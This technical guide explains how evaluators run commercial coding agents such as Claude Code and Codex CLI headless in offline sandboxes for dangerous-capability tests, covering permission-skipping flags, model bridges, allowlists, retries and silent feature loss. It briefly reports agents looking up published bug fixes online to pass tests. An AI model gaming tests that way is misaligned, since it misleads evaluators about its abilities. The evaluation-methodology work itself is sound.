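# Running commercial coding agents in offline sandboxes for dangerous-capability tests

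## Why would an evaluator test a model inside a commercial coding agent?

In a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator gives an AI model a task that would do serious harm if a malicious person carried it out, or a harmless stand-in for one, and records whether the model succeeds. A typical task is breaking into a computer network. Some evaluators work for the company that built the model, and others work for outside organizations.

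A language model cannot attempt such a task alone, because it only takes in and produces text. Other software has to run the commands the model writes, return the results and prompt it for the next step. That software is called the harness (some writers say "scaffold"), and it covers everything around the model that makes it an agent. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of every conversation), the tools, the loop that connects them to the model, and the handling of conversations that grow too long.

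Some companies ship a harness as a product. Programmers install these product agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, to work on code. Evaluators usually write their own harness. METR, a research organisation that tests the most advanced models, mostly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, according to its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

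Customers run commercial coding agents on ordinary computers with an internet connection. Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine with no access to other systems, so that an agent told to attack something cannot reach a real target and agents cannot cheat by looking up answers online. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, gave coding agents real software bugs whose fixes are public on the code-hosting site GitHub. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut off network access.

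A product agent does not work in such a place without changes. The set of changes that makes it work is a port.

### One turn of the agent loop

All these harnesses share the same basic loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes it for Codex CLI, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. Codex assembles a prompt. It contains the system instructions, a definition of each tool, a description of what the agent may touch and when it should ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request.
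2. Codex sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model produces a reply. In this case the reply is a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run `cat README.md`, the command that prints the file.
3. Codex runs the command on the user's machine.
4. Codex adds the tool call and its result to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model asks for another tool, and the loop goes round again, or it writes a message to the user, and the turn is over.

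The trajectory is the ordered record of these steps (model outputs, tool calls and tool results). It can become very long because a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

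### A minimal harness and a product

Harnesses differ in how much they add to this loop, from mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell and a problem to solve, to Claude Code, which adds much more. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, uses mini-SWE-agent for a leaderboard that compares models under the same conditions. Liu and Han ran both harnesses, and the table combines their description with METR's account of Claude Code's subagents.

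| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One, the bash shell | The shell, plus typed tools to read, edit and write files |
| Subagents | None | The main agent can start helpers to search the code or plan next steps |
| Long conversations | No compaction; the attempt stops when the context window is full | Automatic compaction |
| Preamble | About 0.8k tokens | About 16.6k tokens |

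A typed tool has named fields for the model to fill in, such as a file path and the new text, whereas a shell user would compose a command. The preamble is the system prompt and the tool definitions together. Its length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Liu and Han could not see Claude Code's system prompt in its trajectories, so they calculated the preamble's length by subtracting the length of the task text from that of the first request to the model. They did this with one model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The preamble of a third harness, the open-source product OpenCode, was about 7.0k tokens.

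The harness resends the preamble at every step. Over a hundred steps, this adds up to roughly 1.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 80,000 for mini-SWE-agent, though model companies charge much less for text they have just processed.

An evaluator's own harness can be more complex than a commercial coding agent. In METR's ReAct harness, the agent simply acts, sees the result and acts again. But METR's Triframe does more work per action than either product. One subagent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions in parallel, another group rates the proposals, and Triframe carries out only the winner. Codex is structurally close to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. According to METR, the products differ from its harnesses because they use longer and more detailed prompts (including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks) and because each company has optimised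 its harness for its own models. METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any model family.

### What a failed test can support

Success in these tests is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure is. If a model breaks into a test network, it has shown that it can, and it hardly matters which harness it used. A failure shows only that the model did not break in with that particular harness and allowance of time and tokens.

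Much of what evaluators report is reassurance that a model cannot do a dangerous task, and they have to base it on the model's failures in tests. METR's work on time horizons helps support such claims. Its public *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for automated AI research and "rogue replication", partly because its 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A harness that held the model back would have lowered that figure and made the model look safer than it was.

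The reason to test a model inside a commercial coding agent is to improve elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance out of it. An inability claim says that other people couldn't get the model to do something, so the evaluator's elicitation has to be at least as good as theirs. Those people include every customer of the company that sells the model. For the price of a subscription, they get a harness that the company's own engineers have spent months improving for that model, and a criminal needs no special skill to use it. If the evaluator's harness is weaker than the product on the tasks in question, a customer might succeed where the test recorded a failure, which makes the inability claim unsafe.

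The shipped product sets only a minimum for elicitation, since a capable group can write its own tools, change the prompts or spend more on computing. A model that fails a task in Claude Code may still complete it for someone more skilled than the average customer.

The argument also requires only that the evaluator cannot tell beforehand whether the product is the better harness. There are commercial reasons to suspect an advantage. Liu and Han report that one vendor, Zhipu AI, advertises a gain of 2.4 percentage points over Claude Code with the same model in both harnesses. An advertisement is weak evidence, but an evaluator who has never run the product has no evidence against it. The evaluator can either run the model in both harnesses or rely on an earlier comparison with similar models and tasks.

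### The complaint about METR

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, published in April 2026, criticized METR's chart partly because METR did not test any model inside Claude Code or Codex. The critics attributed much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 to those two harnesses rather than to better models. If so, the chart had understated the best available systems since the two products appeared. The critics accepted that METR might want to compare the models themselves, which using a different harness for each would complicate, but asked why it could not also test them inside these products.

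The critics overlooked that METR had already tested both products and had found no significant difference from its own harnesses with the two models in its latest comparison. They added a correction after a reader pointed this out, though one of them said in the comments that the result was very surprising and that they were still trying to make sense of it. The critics also called METR's harness "Inspect", which is the framework METR runs its evaluations on. METR's harnesses are ReAct and Triframe.

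The correction does not invalidate the reasoning behind the complaint. METR had raised the same doubt two months earlier and answered it with measurements on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Those measurements apply to particular models and product versions, and both change quickly. METR expects to repeat the comparison from time to time as new models come out.

A plain harness that is the same for every model is the sensible choice for ranking models, which is why SWE-bench keeps a bash-only leaderboard. But that harness can be too weak to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because such a claim depends on the most that people can get out of the model.

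### Products expect a user

There is good reason to doubt that a product agent will do better in a test. METR points out that customers mostly use these agents interactively and often check on the work, while its test tasks run from start to finish with no human input. Codex's prompt, for example, tells the model when to ask the user for permission, and each turn ends with a message that hands control back. In METR's runs, GPT-5 often finished with a short report and an offer of further help, such as committing its changes to the project's history, although no user was there to respond. METR adds that customers' tasks probably differ somewhat from those in its test suite.

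This is a reason to expect the product to score lower than its reputation suggests, but a weaker reason to leave it out. A real attacker using Claude Code can reject a bad plan and tell the agent to keep going. A headless run, which starts with a command and finishes without human input, leaves out that help. Its result is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what an attacker could do with the product, and the same is true of an unattended run in the evaluator's own harness.

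Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (European Commission, 2025), asks signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". If a company sells its model inside a coding agent, that agent is surely part of the expected use.

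### What a port has to change

An evaluator who uses a product agent has to change it or its surroundings in at least six ways, any of which could affect how well the agent performs.

- The start and end of a run. A command has to take the place of the person who types the request, approves risky steps and decides when the work is finished.
- The route to the model. The product expects to reach its maker's servers over the internet, and the sandbox has no internet. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, a package that runs Claude Code and Codex CLI under Inspect, sends the agent's model requests through a proxy to the evaluation software outside. Such a proxy is a bridge.
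- Tools that need the network. Web search in Codex is a provider-side tool, meaning that it runs on the model company's servers. The evaluator can remove a tool of this kind or offer a bridged tool, which runs outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf. Some local tools need attention as well: OpenCode downloads its file-search program at first use, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance.
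- Permissions and containment. Codex has a sandbox of its own, but this covers only its shell tool, as Bolin explains, and other tools must supply their own protection. The evaluator's sandbox has to hold the entire agent.
- Limits on steps, time and tokens. Liu and Han stopped each agent's main conversation after 300 steps. METR added messages that told the agent how much of its token budget remained, and made the software retry model requests that had timed out.
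- The record. The evaluator needs a full trajectory in order to tell a real failure from a technical fault, and a product's logs may leave out parts of what the model received.

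## How is an interactive agent run with nobody at the keyboard?

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all have a headless mode for use in scripts, so one command starts a run. The settings are harder to get right, because an agent that needs an answer mid-task when nobody is there may wait, stop or carry on without permission to change anything. Inspect SWE handles most of these settings for evaluators who use Inspect. Its changelog (Meridian Labs, 2026) also records, with dates, what has gone wrong in such runs.

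The table gives the basic commands. They come from Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically*, OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* and Google's *Headless mode reference*, except for Gemini's approval flag, which is in *Gemini CLI 使用手冊*, a Chinese version of the product's manual.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a headless run | `claude -p "task"` | `codex exec "task"` | `gemini -p "task"` |
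| Let the agent act freely | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--sandbox danger-full-access` | `--yolo` |
| Output for other software | `--output-format json` | `--json` | `--output-format json` |
| How the run reports its end | A result object | A `turn.completed` or `turn.failed` event | An exit code and a result object |

### Installing a fixed version

These products change quickly. Inspect SWE used version 2.1.3 of Claude Code at the end of January 2026, and by November Anthropic was documenting features of version 2.1.328. According to Anthropic, a standard installation downloads updates in the background and switches to the new version the next time it starts. An evaluation starts the program afresh for every task, so a long evaluation could begin with one version and end with another. An evaluator who installs Claude Code by hand can give the installer an exact version number and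 turn off updates with the variable `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` (Anthropic, *System requirements*).

Inspect SWE automatically copies the agent program into the sandbox. By default, it uses any copy of Claude Code already there and otherwise downloads the current "stable" release, as Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* explains. The stable release is typically about a week old and skips versions with serious faults, according to Anthropic. For Codex CLI, the default is the latest version. The `version` option selects an exact version instead. To run without downloads, the evaluator can build the program into the sandbox image or cache it on the host machine beforehand. The cache keeps only the five most recent downloads, so anyone who hopes to repeat a test months later should store the program elsewhere.

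Meridian Labs has twice had to pin an agent to an older version. In October 2025 it pinned Codex CLI to 0.44.0 because later versions had a file-editing tool, `apply_patch`, of a type that Inspect could not yet handle. It moved to the newest version nine days later, but anyone who tested Codex in between did so without a tool that customers had. In January 2026 it pinned Claude Code to 2.1.3 to avoid a compaction bug that appeared when model requests went through a gateway, and it lifted the restriction ten days later. The bug could have damaged long runs in particular, and testers looking at the score would have seen only that the model did badly on long tasks.

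The wrapper also shapes the agent, so its version matters as well as the product's. In September 2025 Inspect SWE began giving Codex the system prompt written for the model GPT-5-Codex. In December it switched to the GPT-5.1 prompt, which adds advice on using the planning tool. Two evaluators running the same version of Codex with different versions of Inspect SWE could therefore have given the model different instructions. The version numbers of Codex, Inspect SWE and Inspect all belong in the results.

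Version 0.2.52 of Inspect SWE came out on 9 May 2026. Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026) lists another 21 releases by 19 November, with their dates but not what changed. An evaluator with a recent version should check its defaults rather than rely on those from May.

### What the agent loads when it starts

A headless run of Claude Code loads the same material as an interactive session, including instruction files in the working folder, plugins, and any extra tools configured on the machine. A clean sandbox usually contains little of this material, but leftovers in a shared image could change the agent's behavior without anyone noticing.

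For scripts, Anthropic provides the `--bare` flag, which skips all of this so that a command gives the same result on every machine. But it also cuts the agent's tools down to a shell, file reading and file editing, which makes Claude Code much more like the minimal harness it is supposed to differ from. In May 2026 Anthropic recommended bare mode for scripted use and planned to make it the default for `-p`. If that happens, an evaluation that uses the newest version without checking would start testing this reduced version.

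A dangerous-capability test should leave out Claude Code's `--restricted` flag, even though Anthropic describes it as being for evaluation harnesses. The flag is meant for a shared machine on which Claude Code must not run commands. It removes the tools that run commands or code, unless the evaluator names them one by one, and it blocks the mode that skips permission prompts. An agent without a shell can hardly attempt to break into a network, so the test should rely on a separate sandbox instead.

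By default, Codex starts only inside a Git repository, a folder whose past versions the programmer can restore. Many test tasks do not provide one, but the flag `--skip-git-repo-check` removes this requirement.

### Permission prompts

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most file changes and shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that these requests prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions since version 2.1.283 start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. But since version 2.1.302, a headless run with no permission mode set starts in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval. The agent can still read files, and it may finish normally with a message about what it couldn't do. The run would then be scored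 as an ordinary failure, even though its trajectory would show many denied actions.

Before version 2.1.302, some headless runs could also start in auto mode, including runs with telemetry (the reporting of usage data to the vendor) turned off, which is a natural setting for a sandbox. In that mode, the reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or target unfamiliar infrastructure. In a hacking test, it might well block the steps the evaluator wants to see, and the result would then reflect the combined behavior of the tested model and its reviewer.

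The evaluator avoids both problems by setting `--dangerously-skip-permissions` explicitly. However, on Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode as root, the administrator account, unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox. It also still checks for certain deletions, such as removing the home folder or the working folder, and denies them in a headless run. A separate setting turns off that check. The check should rarely affect the outcome of a task, but an agent in the evaluator's harness would not encounter it at all.

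`codex exec` starts in a read-only sandbox, so it cannot write files by default. OpenAI offers `workspace-write` for edits and `danger-full-access` for everything else, and advises using `danger-full-access` only in a controlled environment such as an isolated container. Anthropic gives similar advice about skipping permission prompts. In both cases, the evaluator's sandbox has to provide the protection that the prompts gave.

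### Standard input and credentials

Standard input is the channel through which a program receives typed text or another program's output. Claude Code reads it in headless mode, and Codex adds its contents to the prompt as context. If the evaluation software opens this channel and never closes it, a program that reads to the end of its input will wait forever. Meridian Labs began closing standard input in September 2025 because runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, did not work properly otherwise. In February 2026 it switched to connecting standard input to `/dev/null`, an empty source that ends immediately. A run that hangs this way uses up its time limit and scores zero, but it is easy to recognise because the model has done nothing.

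The products also check for a login. On first use, Claude Code sends the user to a browser to log in or, if it finds an API key (the password for paid access to a model) on the machine, asks whether it may use it. In bare mode it ignores saved logins and needs a key. `codex exec` uses a saved login by default, or a key in the variable `CODEX_API_KEY`. OpenAI warns against setting keys where other code in the same job can read them. This matters more when the agent's task is to break into systems. With Inspect SWE, the real key can stay outside the sandbox because Inspect makes the calls to the model company.

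The program inside may still fail its own login check. Until February 2026, Claude Code could fail this check in the sandbox without an error message, which Meridian Labs fixed by writing a token into the configuration before the program started. A silent failure is worse than a crash because, with no error to mark the run as invalid, the evaluation software may keep it, and the model would appear to have achieved nothing. Running one trivial task, such as creating a file with a given name, exposes this fault and most permission faults before the real tests begin.

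### Limits and timeouts

Claude Code has no limit on turns unless the evaluator sets `--max-turns`. `--max-budget-usd` stops a run at a given cost, but Claude Code estimates the cost itself, so a run may exceed the limit. Spending from earlier runs of a resumed conversation does not count, so an agent sent back for a second attempt gets a new budget. Limits set in Inspect, outside the product, are better for comparisons because they work the same way for every harness.

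Even then, the same limit can affect agents differently. One action in Triframe takes many more model calls than one in ReAct, so a limit on steps favours Triframe. A limit on tokens can disadvantage products with long preambles. If the limit were two million tokens, including everything sent to the model, Claude Code's preamble alone would use up most of it over a hundred steps, while mini-SWE-agent's would use hardly any. An evaluator can avoid this by setting a generous limit or by counting only the tokens the model writes.

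The *Changelog* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that maintains Inspect, shows that Inspect's handling of limits was still changing in late 2026. Until the release of 31 October, reaching a limit set on a product agent in the sandbox ended the whole sample (one run of one task) rather than just the agent. Any later steps the evaluator had planned, such as a turn for a second agent, were lost. Two other releases that month corrected how Inspect measured working time when several things ran at once, which matters when comparing a harness that uses parallel subagents with one that doesn't.

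Timeouts are harder to notice than limits. Until April 2026, Codex CLI under Inspect SWE allowed five minutes for a streamed request to OpenAI, in which the reply arrives piece by piece. Meridian Labs raised this to sixty minutes. Models tend to think longest about the hardest problems, so the short timeout probably affected difficult tasks most, and evaluators rely on those tasks to find what a model can't do. The results would look like those of a model that can do easy tasks but not hard ones, which makes them much more likely to mislead an evaluator than a login fault that ruins every run.

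Claude Code had timeouts too. On 31 January 2026, Meridian Labs added an option to retry after a timeout, but for ten days the package checked only one of the program's two output channels for the error message. Meridian Labs removed the option later in February, after moving to a more robust way of running long processes. Since October, Inspect has also had an option, off by default, to keep checking on a command while the sandbox briefly stalls instead of failing the run.

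### Knowing that the agent has finished

In a headless run, the program exits when the model writes a message without calling a tool, even if the message is a question to an absent user. The evaluator has to work out why it exited. Gemini CLI returns exit code 0 for success, 1 for a general error or a failed request to the model, 42 for invalid input and 53 for reaching the turn limit. Codex marks each turn as completed or failed. Claude Code can report every retry of a model request and its cause, such as a rate limit or a login failure.

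"Success" in these reports means only that the program ended normally. The evaluator scores separately whether the agent did the task, usually by checking the state of the sandbox or a submitted answer.

The reports are also only as reliable as the information the product receives. Before Inspect's release of 9 October 2026, when the model company sent an error partway through a streamed reply, the agent received a garbled but apparently successful reply, with no clear sign that it should try again. Evaluators with results from before that date can search the records for replies that break off. The current Inspect SWE requires a version of Inspect with both this fix and the one for limits.

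### Retries and second attempts

Since March 2026, Inspect SWE has by default restarted Claude Code up to three times after an unexpected crash and retried refusals up to three times. According to Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI* and *OpenCode*, it retries those agents' refusals only if the evaluator asks, and it has no option to retry after a crash. An evaluator who keeps the defaults therefore gives Claude Code more chances than Codex.

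A small crash rate can distort a comparison between harnesses. Suppose a model would solve half its tasks in either of two harnesses, but one of them crashes in 5 percent of runs. Without retries, the model scores 47.5 percent in that harness. With up to three retries, almost every run finishes (all four tries would crash in fewer than one run in 100,000, if crashes are independent) and the score returns to 50 percent. That 2.5-point difference is about as large as the advantage over Claude Code that Zhipu AI advertises for its own product. Crashed runs should be retried because a crash gives no information about the model, but both harnesses need the same retry rule.

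The retry option covers requests refused by a content filter, and such refusals are likely in a test that asks for an attack. A refusal scores the same as an inability, but it is evidence about the company's safeguards, not the model's skill. To support a claim of inability, the evaluator should retry refused requests and count separately any runs that still end in a refusal. The retries probably miss refusals written by the model itself, because the software treats them as ordinary replies. If only one harness retries, it will appear more capable just because it sent more requests.

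The `attempts` option scores the agent's answer and, if it is wrong, sends the agent back to try again. With a 30 percent chance of success each time and independent attempts, three attempts would raise the score to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). Real attempts are not independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake or benefit from knowing that its first answer was wrong. Either way, a score after three attempts is not comparable to a score after one. Allowing several attempts can be realistic, since someone breaking into a computer network usually knows whether they got in, but then the evaluator's own harness must allow them too.

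Second attempts also depend on the agent having the conversation history from the first. In Claude Code, `--continue` reopens the latest conversation in the folder, and `--resume` opens the one with a given session ID. Inspect SWE stopped using `--continue` in April 2026 because it sometimes dropped the history. An affected agent would have started again with no memory of its work and might have repeated an approach that had already failed. This could not have been detected from the scores alone, because the first attempt was unaffected and the second would have looked as if the model had simply failed to learn from the first.

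## How does the agent reach its model from a sandbox without a network?

A commercial coding agent has to reach its model at every step, so it can't act at all in a fully isolated sandbox. Evaluators use either a bridge, which carries model requests out through the evaluation software, or a network allowlist, which blocks every destination except the model's server.

### The bridge and the allowlist

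Inspect connects the agent to its model through a bridge, which UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes as a proxy server inside the container that listens on the loopback address, which only programs in the same sandbox can reach. The evaluator sets the agent's base URL, the address of its model server, to the proxy's address. For Claude Code the setting is `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=http://localhost:13131`, while agents that use OpenAI's or Google's format use `OPENAI_BASE_URL` or `GOOGLE_GEMINI_BASE_URL`. The proxy relays each request to Inspect on the host machine, and Inspect calls the model company. This works even when the container has no network, because Inspect controls the container from the host and can pass data in and out. The real API key stays on the host.

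Harbor, the software Liu and Han used to run their agents, can restrict network access to an allowlist of servers. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, the evaluator sets `network_mode = "allowlist"` in the task's configuration file and names the permitted servers under `allowed_hosts`. A helper process next to the agent's container enforces the list with firewall rules. The evaluator can apply the list only to the period when the agent is working, so Harbor can first download and install Claude Code and then block everything except Anthropic's API. If the computing platform cannot enforce the requested policy, Harbor rejects the run instead of applying a weaker policy.

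The allowlist is the more faithful design, because the product's requests reach the company as a customer's would. But the product then needs a working credential inside the sandbox, where the agent can read it. The allowlist also works by server, not by individual service, so allowing Anthropic's API also allows the web search that runs there, unless the evaluator turns that off separately. And because the evaluation software handles none of the requests, the evaluator has to rely on the product's own logs. With a bridge, Inspect captures every model call, including the system prompt that Liu and Han could not find in Claude Code's logs.

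The two designs can be combined. For some models, Liu and Han put a proxy between Claude Code and the model's server to adjust the requests. Their allowlist also admitted the host machine, which served a copy of the software packages the agents might need to install.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an evaluator tests Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code under Inspect.

1. Inspect opens the bridge and starts Claude Code with `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` set to the bridge's address and `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` set to a placeholder, since Claude Code expects a credential. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* warns that values in a Claude Code settings file override these variables. A file left over in a shared image could therefore send the requests to the wrong address.
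2. Claude Code sends `POST /v1/messages?beta=true` to the bridge. The body contains the model's name, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the whole conversation and settings for reasoning. A header called `anthropic-beta` lists the pre-release features the request uses.
3. The proxy checks that the body is in JSON, a standard data format, and relays the request to Inspect.
4. Inspect chooses a model. It looks up the name in `model_aliases`, a list the evaluator can supply, and then tries an optional function called `model_resolver`. If neither applies, the request goes to the model under test, whatever name it contains. Inspect logs a warning for each name it does not recognise.
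5. Inspect builds a new request from the parts it keeps, adds its own settings and the real key, and sends it to Anthropic.
6. The reply returns through the proxy in Anthropic's format, and Claude Code continues its loop as usual.

Steps 4 and 5 can make the request differ from the one a customer's copy of Claude Code would have sent. Inspect always keeps the system prompt, the tools, the required answer format and a few similar fields, so most of what defines the harness stays the same. The table shows what Inspect changes by default.

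| What the agent sends | What Inspect does | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, output limit, reasoning effort | Drops them and uses its own settings or the model company's defaults | `forward_generation_config=True` |
| `anthropic-beta` and nearly all other headers | Drops them | `forward_client_headers`, with each permitted value listed |
| The name of a smaller model for background calls | Sends the call to the model under test | `model_aliases` |
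| A reference to a conversation stored at OpenAI | Rejects the request | No option; the agent must send the whole conversation |

### Output limit and reasoning effort

UK AISI drops these settings because a product tunes them for the model named in its configuration, which may not be the model that answers. For example, a small output limit can make requests fail on a model that reasons at length before it replies. This is a good reason to drop the settings when Claude Code uses another company's model, but not when it uses a Claude model, because Anthropic chose the values for its own models. Such tuning is also one reason to test the product.

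Reasoning effort probably matters most. Claude Code sends an effort setting with its requests, and on the newest Claude models it can change the effort from one turn to the next. When Inspect drops the setting, the model uses the effort the evaluator configured or, if there is none, the company's default. If this is lower than the effort Claude Code requested, the model reasons less at each step and could fail a task that it would complete for a customer, while a higher effort may make the test overstate what the product can do.

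A low output limit can cut off a reply before the agent gets to its tool call. Liu and Han saw this when they ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, although the limit there was OpenCode's own. In 34 runs, the last reply stopped at 32,000 tokens, and 33 of those runs failed. Temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, is less of a concern because none of the three harnesses they tested sends a temperature setting, so Inspect has none to drop.

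With `forward_generation_config=True`, the product's values apply again, but any values set in Inspect's own model configuration still override them. An evaluator who turns the option on but leaves an old effort setting in Inspect's configuration will keep testing the agent at that effort.

### Beta features

Many of Claude Code's newer features require both a value in the request's `anthropic-beta` header and a matching field in the body. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, if a relay drops the header value but forwards the field, Anthropic's server returns an error, and if it drops both, the feature turns off without an error.

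Two features, extended context and interleaved thinking, need only the header, so they always disappear silently when a relay strips it. Extended context gives the model a larger context window, and interleaved thinking lets it reason between tool calls. Without interleaved thinking, an agent might choose its next command without first reasoning about the last result, which could hurt its performance on the long, uncertain tasks that matter in a dangerous-capability test.

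Claude Code can recover from some of the errors by sending the request again without the rejected part. The run then continues without the feature, and readers can't tell this from the score. Recovery mostly depends on the wording of the error message, so a relay that rewrites error messages can turn a recoverable problem into a failed run.

Anthropic tells gateway operators to pass the beta-features header on unchanged, because the list of features grows with each release. UK AISI instead makes the evaluator list each permitted value, because a header can change the billing, limits or behaviour of requests made with the evaluator's key. This caution makes sense when the program inside the sandbox may be hostile, but the evaluator has to update the list whenever the product changes. Inspect logs a warning when it drops a value, so the evaluator can find missing values with a short trial run.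 The evaluator can also set the beta features on the Inspect model itself, and Inspect then sends them with every request.

Beta features may also explain the compaction bug that made Meridian Labs hold Claude Code at version 2.1.3. The Inspect SWE release that introduced the hold also added support for `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_EXPERIMENTAL_BETAS`, which stops Claude Code from sending most pre-release features. One of these is context management, which edits long conversations on Anthropic's side. Until version 2.1.304, Claude Code did not retry when a server rejected this feature. A relay that dropped the feature's header but kept its field would have caused that rejection. This would fit the symptoms, but Meridian Labs did not confirm it as the cause.

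Turning off the beta features makes a run more reliable, but it means testing an older style of agent. The setting also removes tool search, which lets Claude Code look up the definitions of extra tools only when it needs them, so all those definitions go into the prompt from the start. It does not remove extended context, interleaved thinking or the effort setting.

### Small changes to the conversation

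Claude Code begins its system prompt with a short block of text containing its version number and a fingerprint of the conversation. Anthropic's server removes the block before the model reads the prompt, but only if it arrives unchanged as the first part. If a relay merges or reorders the parts of the system prompt, the block can reach the model. This is unlikely to affect a hacking task, but it could raise costs in versions before 2.1.181. In those versions the block changed with every request, and a prompt that starts differently each time does not get the discount on recently processed text. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ATTRIBUTION_HEADER=0` leaves the block out.

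Changes to earlier messages can do more harm. Claude's replies include its reasoning in signed blocks, which Claude Code sends back with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's server can check that everything before a block is unchanged since the model wrote that block. If the check fails, Claude Code retries without the earlier reasoning and leaves it out for the rest of the run. The model then continues a long task without its record of why it took the earlier steps.

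An evaluator can cause this by accident. For example, they might use Inspect SWE's `filter` option, which changes requests on their way to the model, to add a reminder of how many tokens are left. Claude Code's own copy of the conversation would not contain the reminder, so the next request would omit it and no longer match the one the model answered. To prevent this, the filter would have to put the same reminder back in the same place in every later request.

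### Stored conversations

OpenAI's current request format, Responses, lets a program store the conversation on OpenAI's servers and send only the new part, using the `previous_response_id` field to refer to the rest. Inspect's bridge doesn't store conversations, so it rejects such a request with an error. According to Bolin, Codex CLI sends the whole conversation each time, which avoids the problem. An agent that relied on stored conversations would fail at its second request, so the fault would be easy to find.

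The bridge also ignores an agent's request for OpenAI to shorten overlong conversations. An agent that depends on this shortening could run normally for an hour and then stop with an error when the context window is full. The evaluator can turn on shortening in Inspect's model settings.

### Background calls and model names

Claude Code can use a smaller, cheaper model for background jobs such as naming a session or summarising text. Under Inspect, these calls normally go to the model under test, which makes them slower and more expensive, and the extra tokens may count towards the run's limit. The stronger model may also write better summaries. If this affects the score at all, it should raise it, so it does little to weaken a claim that the model cannot do the task.

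Claude Code normally uses a smaller model for background work, and an evaluator who wants to keep that arrangement has to stop the main model from replacing the smaller one in up to three places. When Claude Code connects through a gateway with `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN`, it uses the main model for background work unless `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_HAIKU_MODEL` names another. Inspect SWE has separate options for the small model (`haiku_model`) and for subagents (`subagent_model`), and Meridian Labs sets both to the main model by default. The bridge comes after these settings, so an entry in `model_aliases` has no effect until Claude Code sends the smaller model's name.

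Restoring the smaller model is not always wise. Some evaluators test a version of a model without its safeguards, to find out what it could do if someone removed them. If the smaller model is a public version, it still has its safeguards and might refuse to summarise the details of an attack, which would make the tested model look less capable than it is.

Inspect accepts `inspect` as a general name for the main model, the one under test, but Claude Code does not recognise this name and assumes a context window of one million tokens. If the real window is smaller, compaction may start too late or not at all. Using the model's real name, such as `claude-sonnet-5-5`, avoids this, and Inspect still sends the request to the same place.

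### Another company's model in the product

Inspect's bridge accepts requests in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's formats and can pass them to any model Inspect supports. Meridian Labs points out that this lets any model run in any of its agents. An evaluator can run a Chinese open-weight model in Claude Code, as a criminal might. But the bridge then has to translate requests from one company's format to another's, and some features have no equivalent. The missing `apply_patch` tool in Codex was one such problem.

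Liu and Han ran into several such problems when they used Claude Code with models from other companies. They served two Qwen models with vLLM, an open-source program for running models, which accepts Anthropic's format but ignores the effort field. Claude Code set that field to `xhigh` on every request. This was harmless because `xhigh` was already the default for those models. Each step in Claude Code was also about twice as slow with vLLM, because of how the two programs handle caching, so Liu and Han gave Claude Code twice as much time as the other harnesses. With equal time limits, the slowdown could have looked like a weakness of the harness.

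Liu and Han's proxy had to change the conversation for the model HY4-Preview. Claude Code inserts some reminders as extra system messages between the ordinary messages. The proxy moved these reminders into the preceding user message without changing the content or its order. It also explicitly turned on the model's reasoning.

Liu and Han also had to correct the context window that Claude Code assumed. With GLM-5.3-Flash and the default setting, Claude Code typically began compaction at about 168,000 tokens, well over the Qwen models' limit of 131,000. For the Qwen models, they set `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_COMPACT_WINDOW` to 110,000, and compaction then began at around 78,000.

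A translation layer can fail by forwarding too much as well as too little. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a failure on 13 February 2026 in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to models from many companies. Claude Code had begun sending beta headers that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services did not support, and LiteLLM forwarded them all. For about three hours, requests containing the new headers failed on those services, while requests to Anthropic itself went through. An evaluator would notice such an outage at once, whereas Liu and Han found the ignored effort field only because they checked for it with a test prompt.

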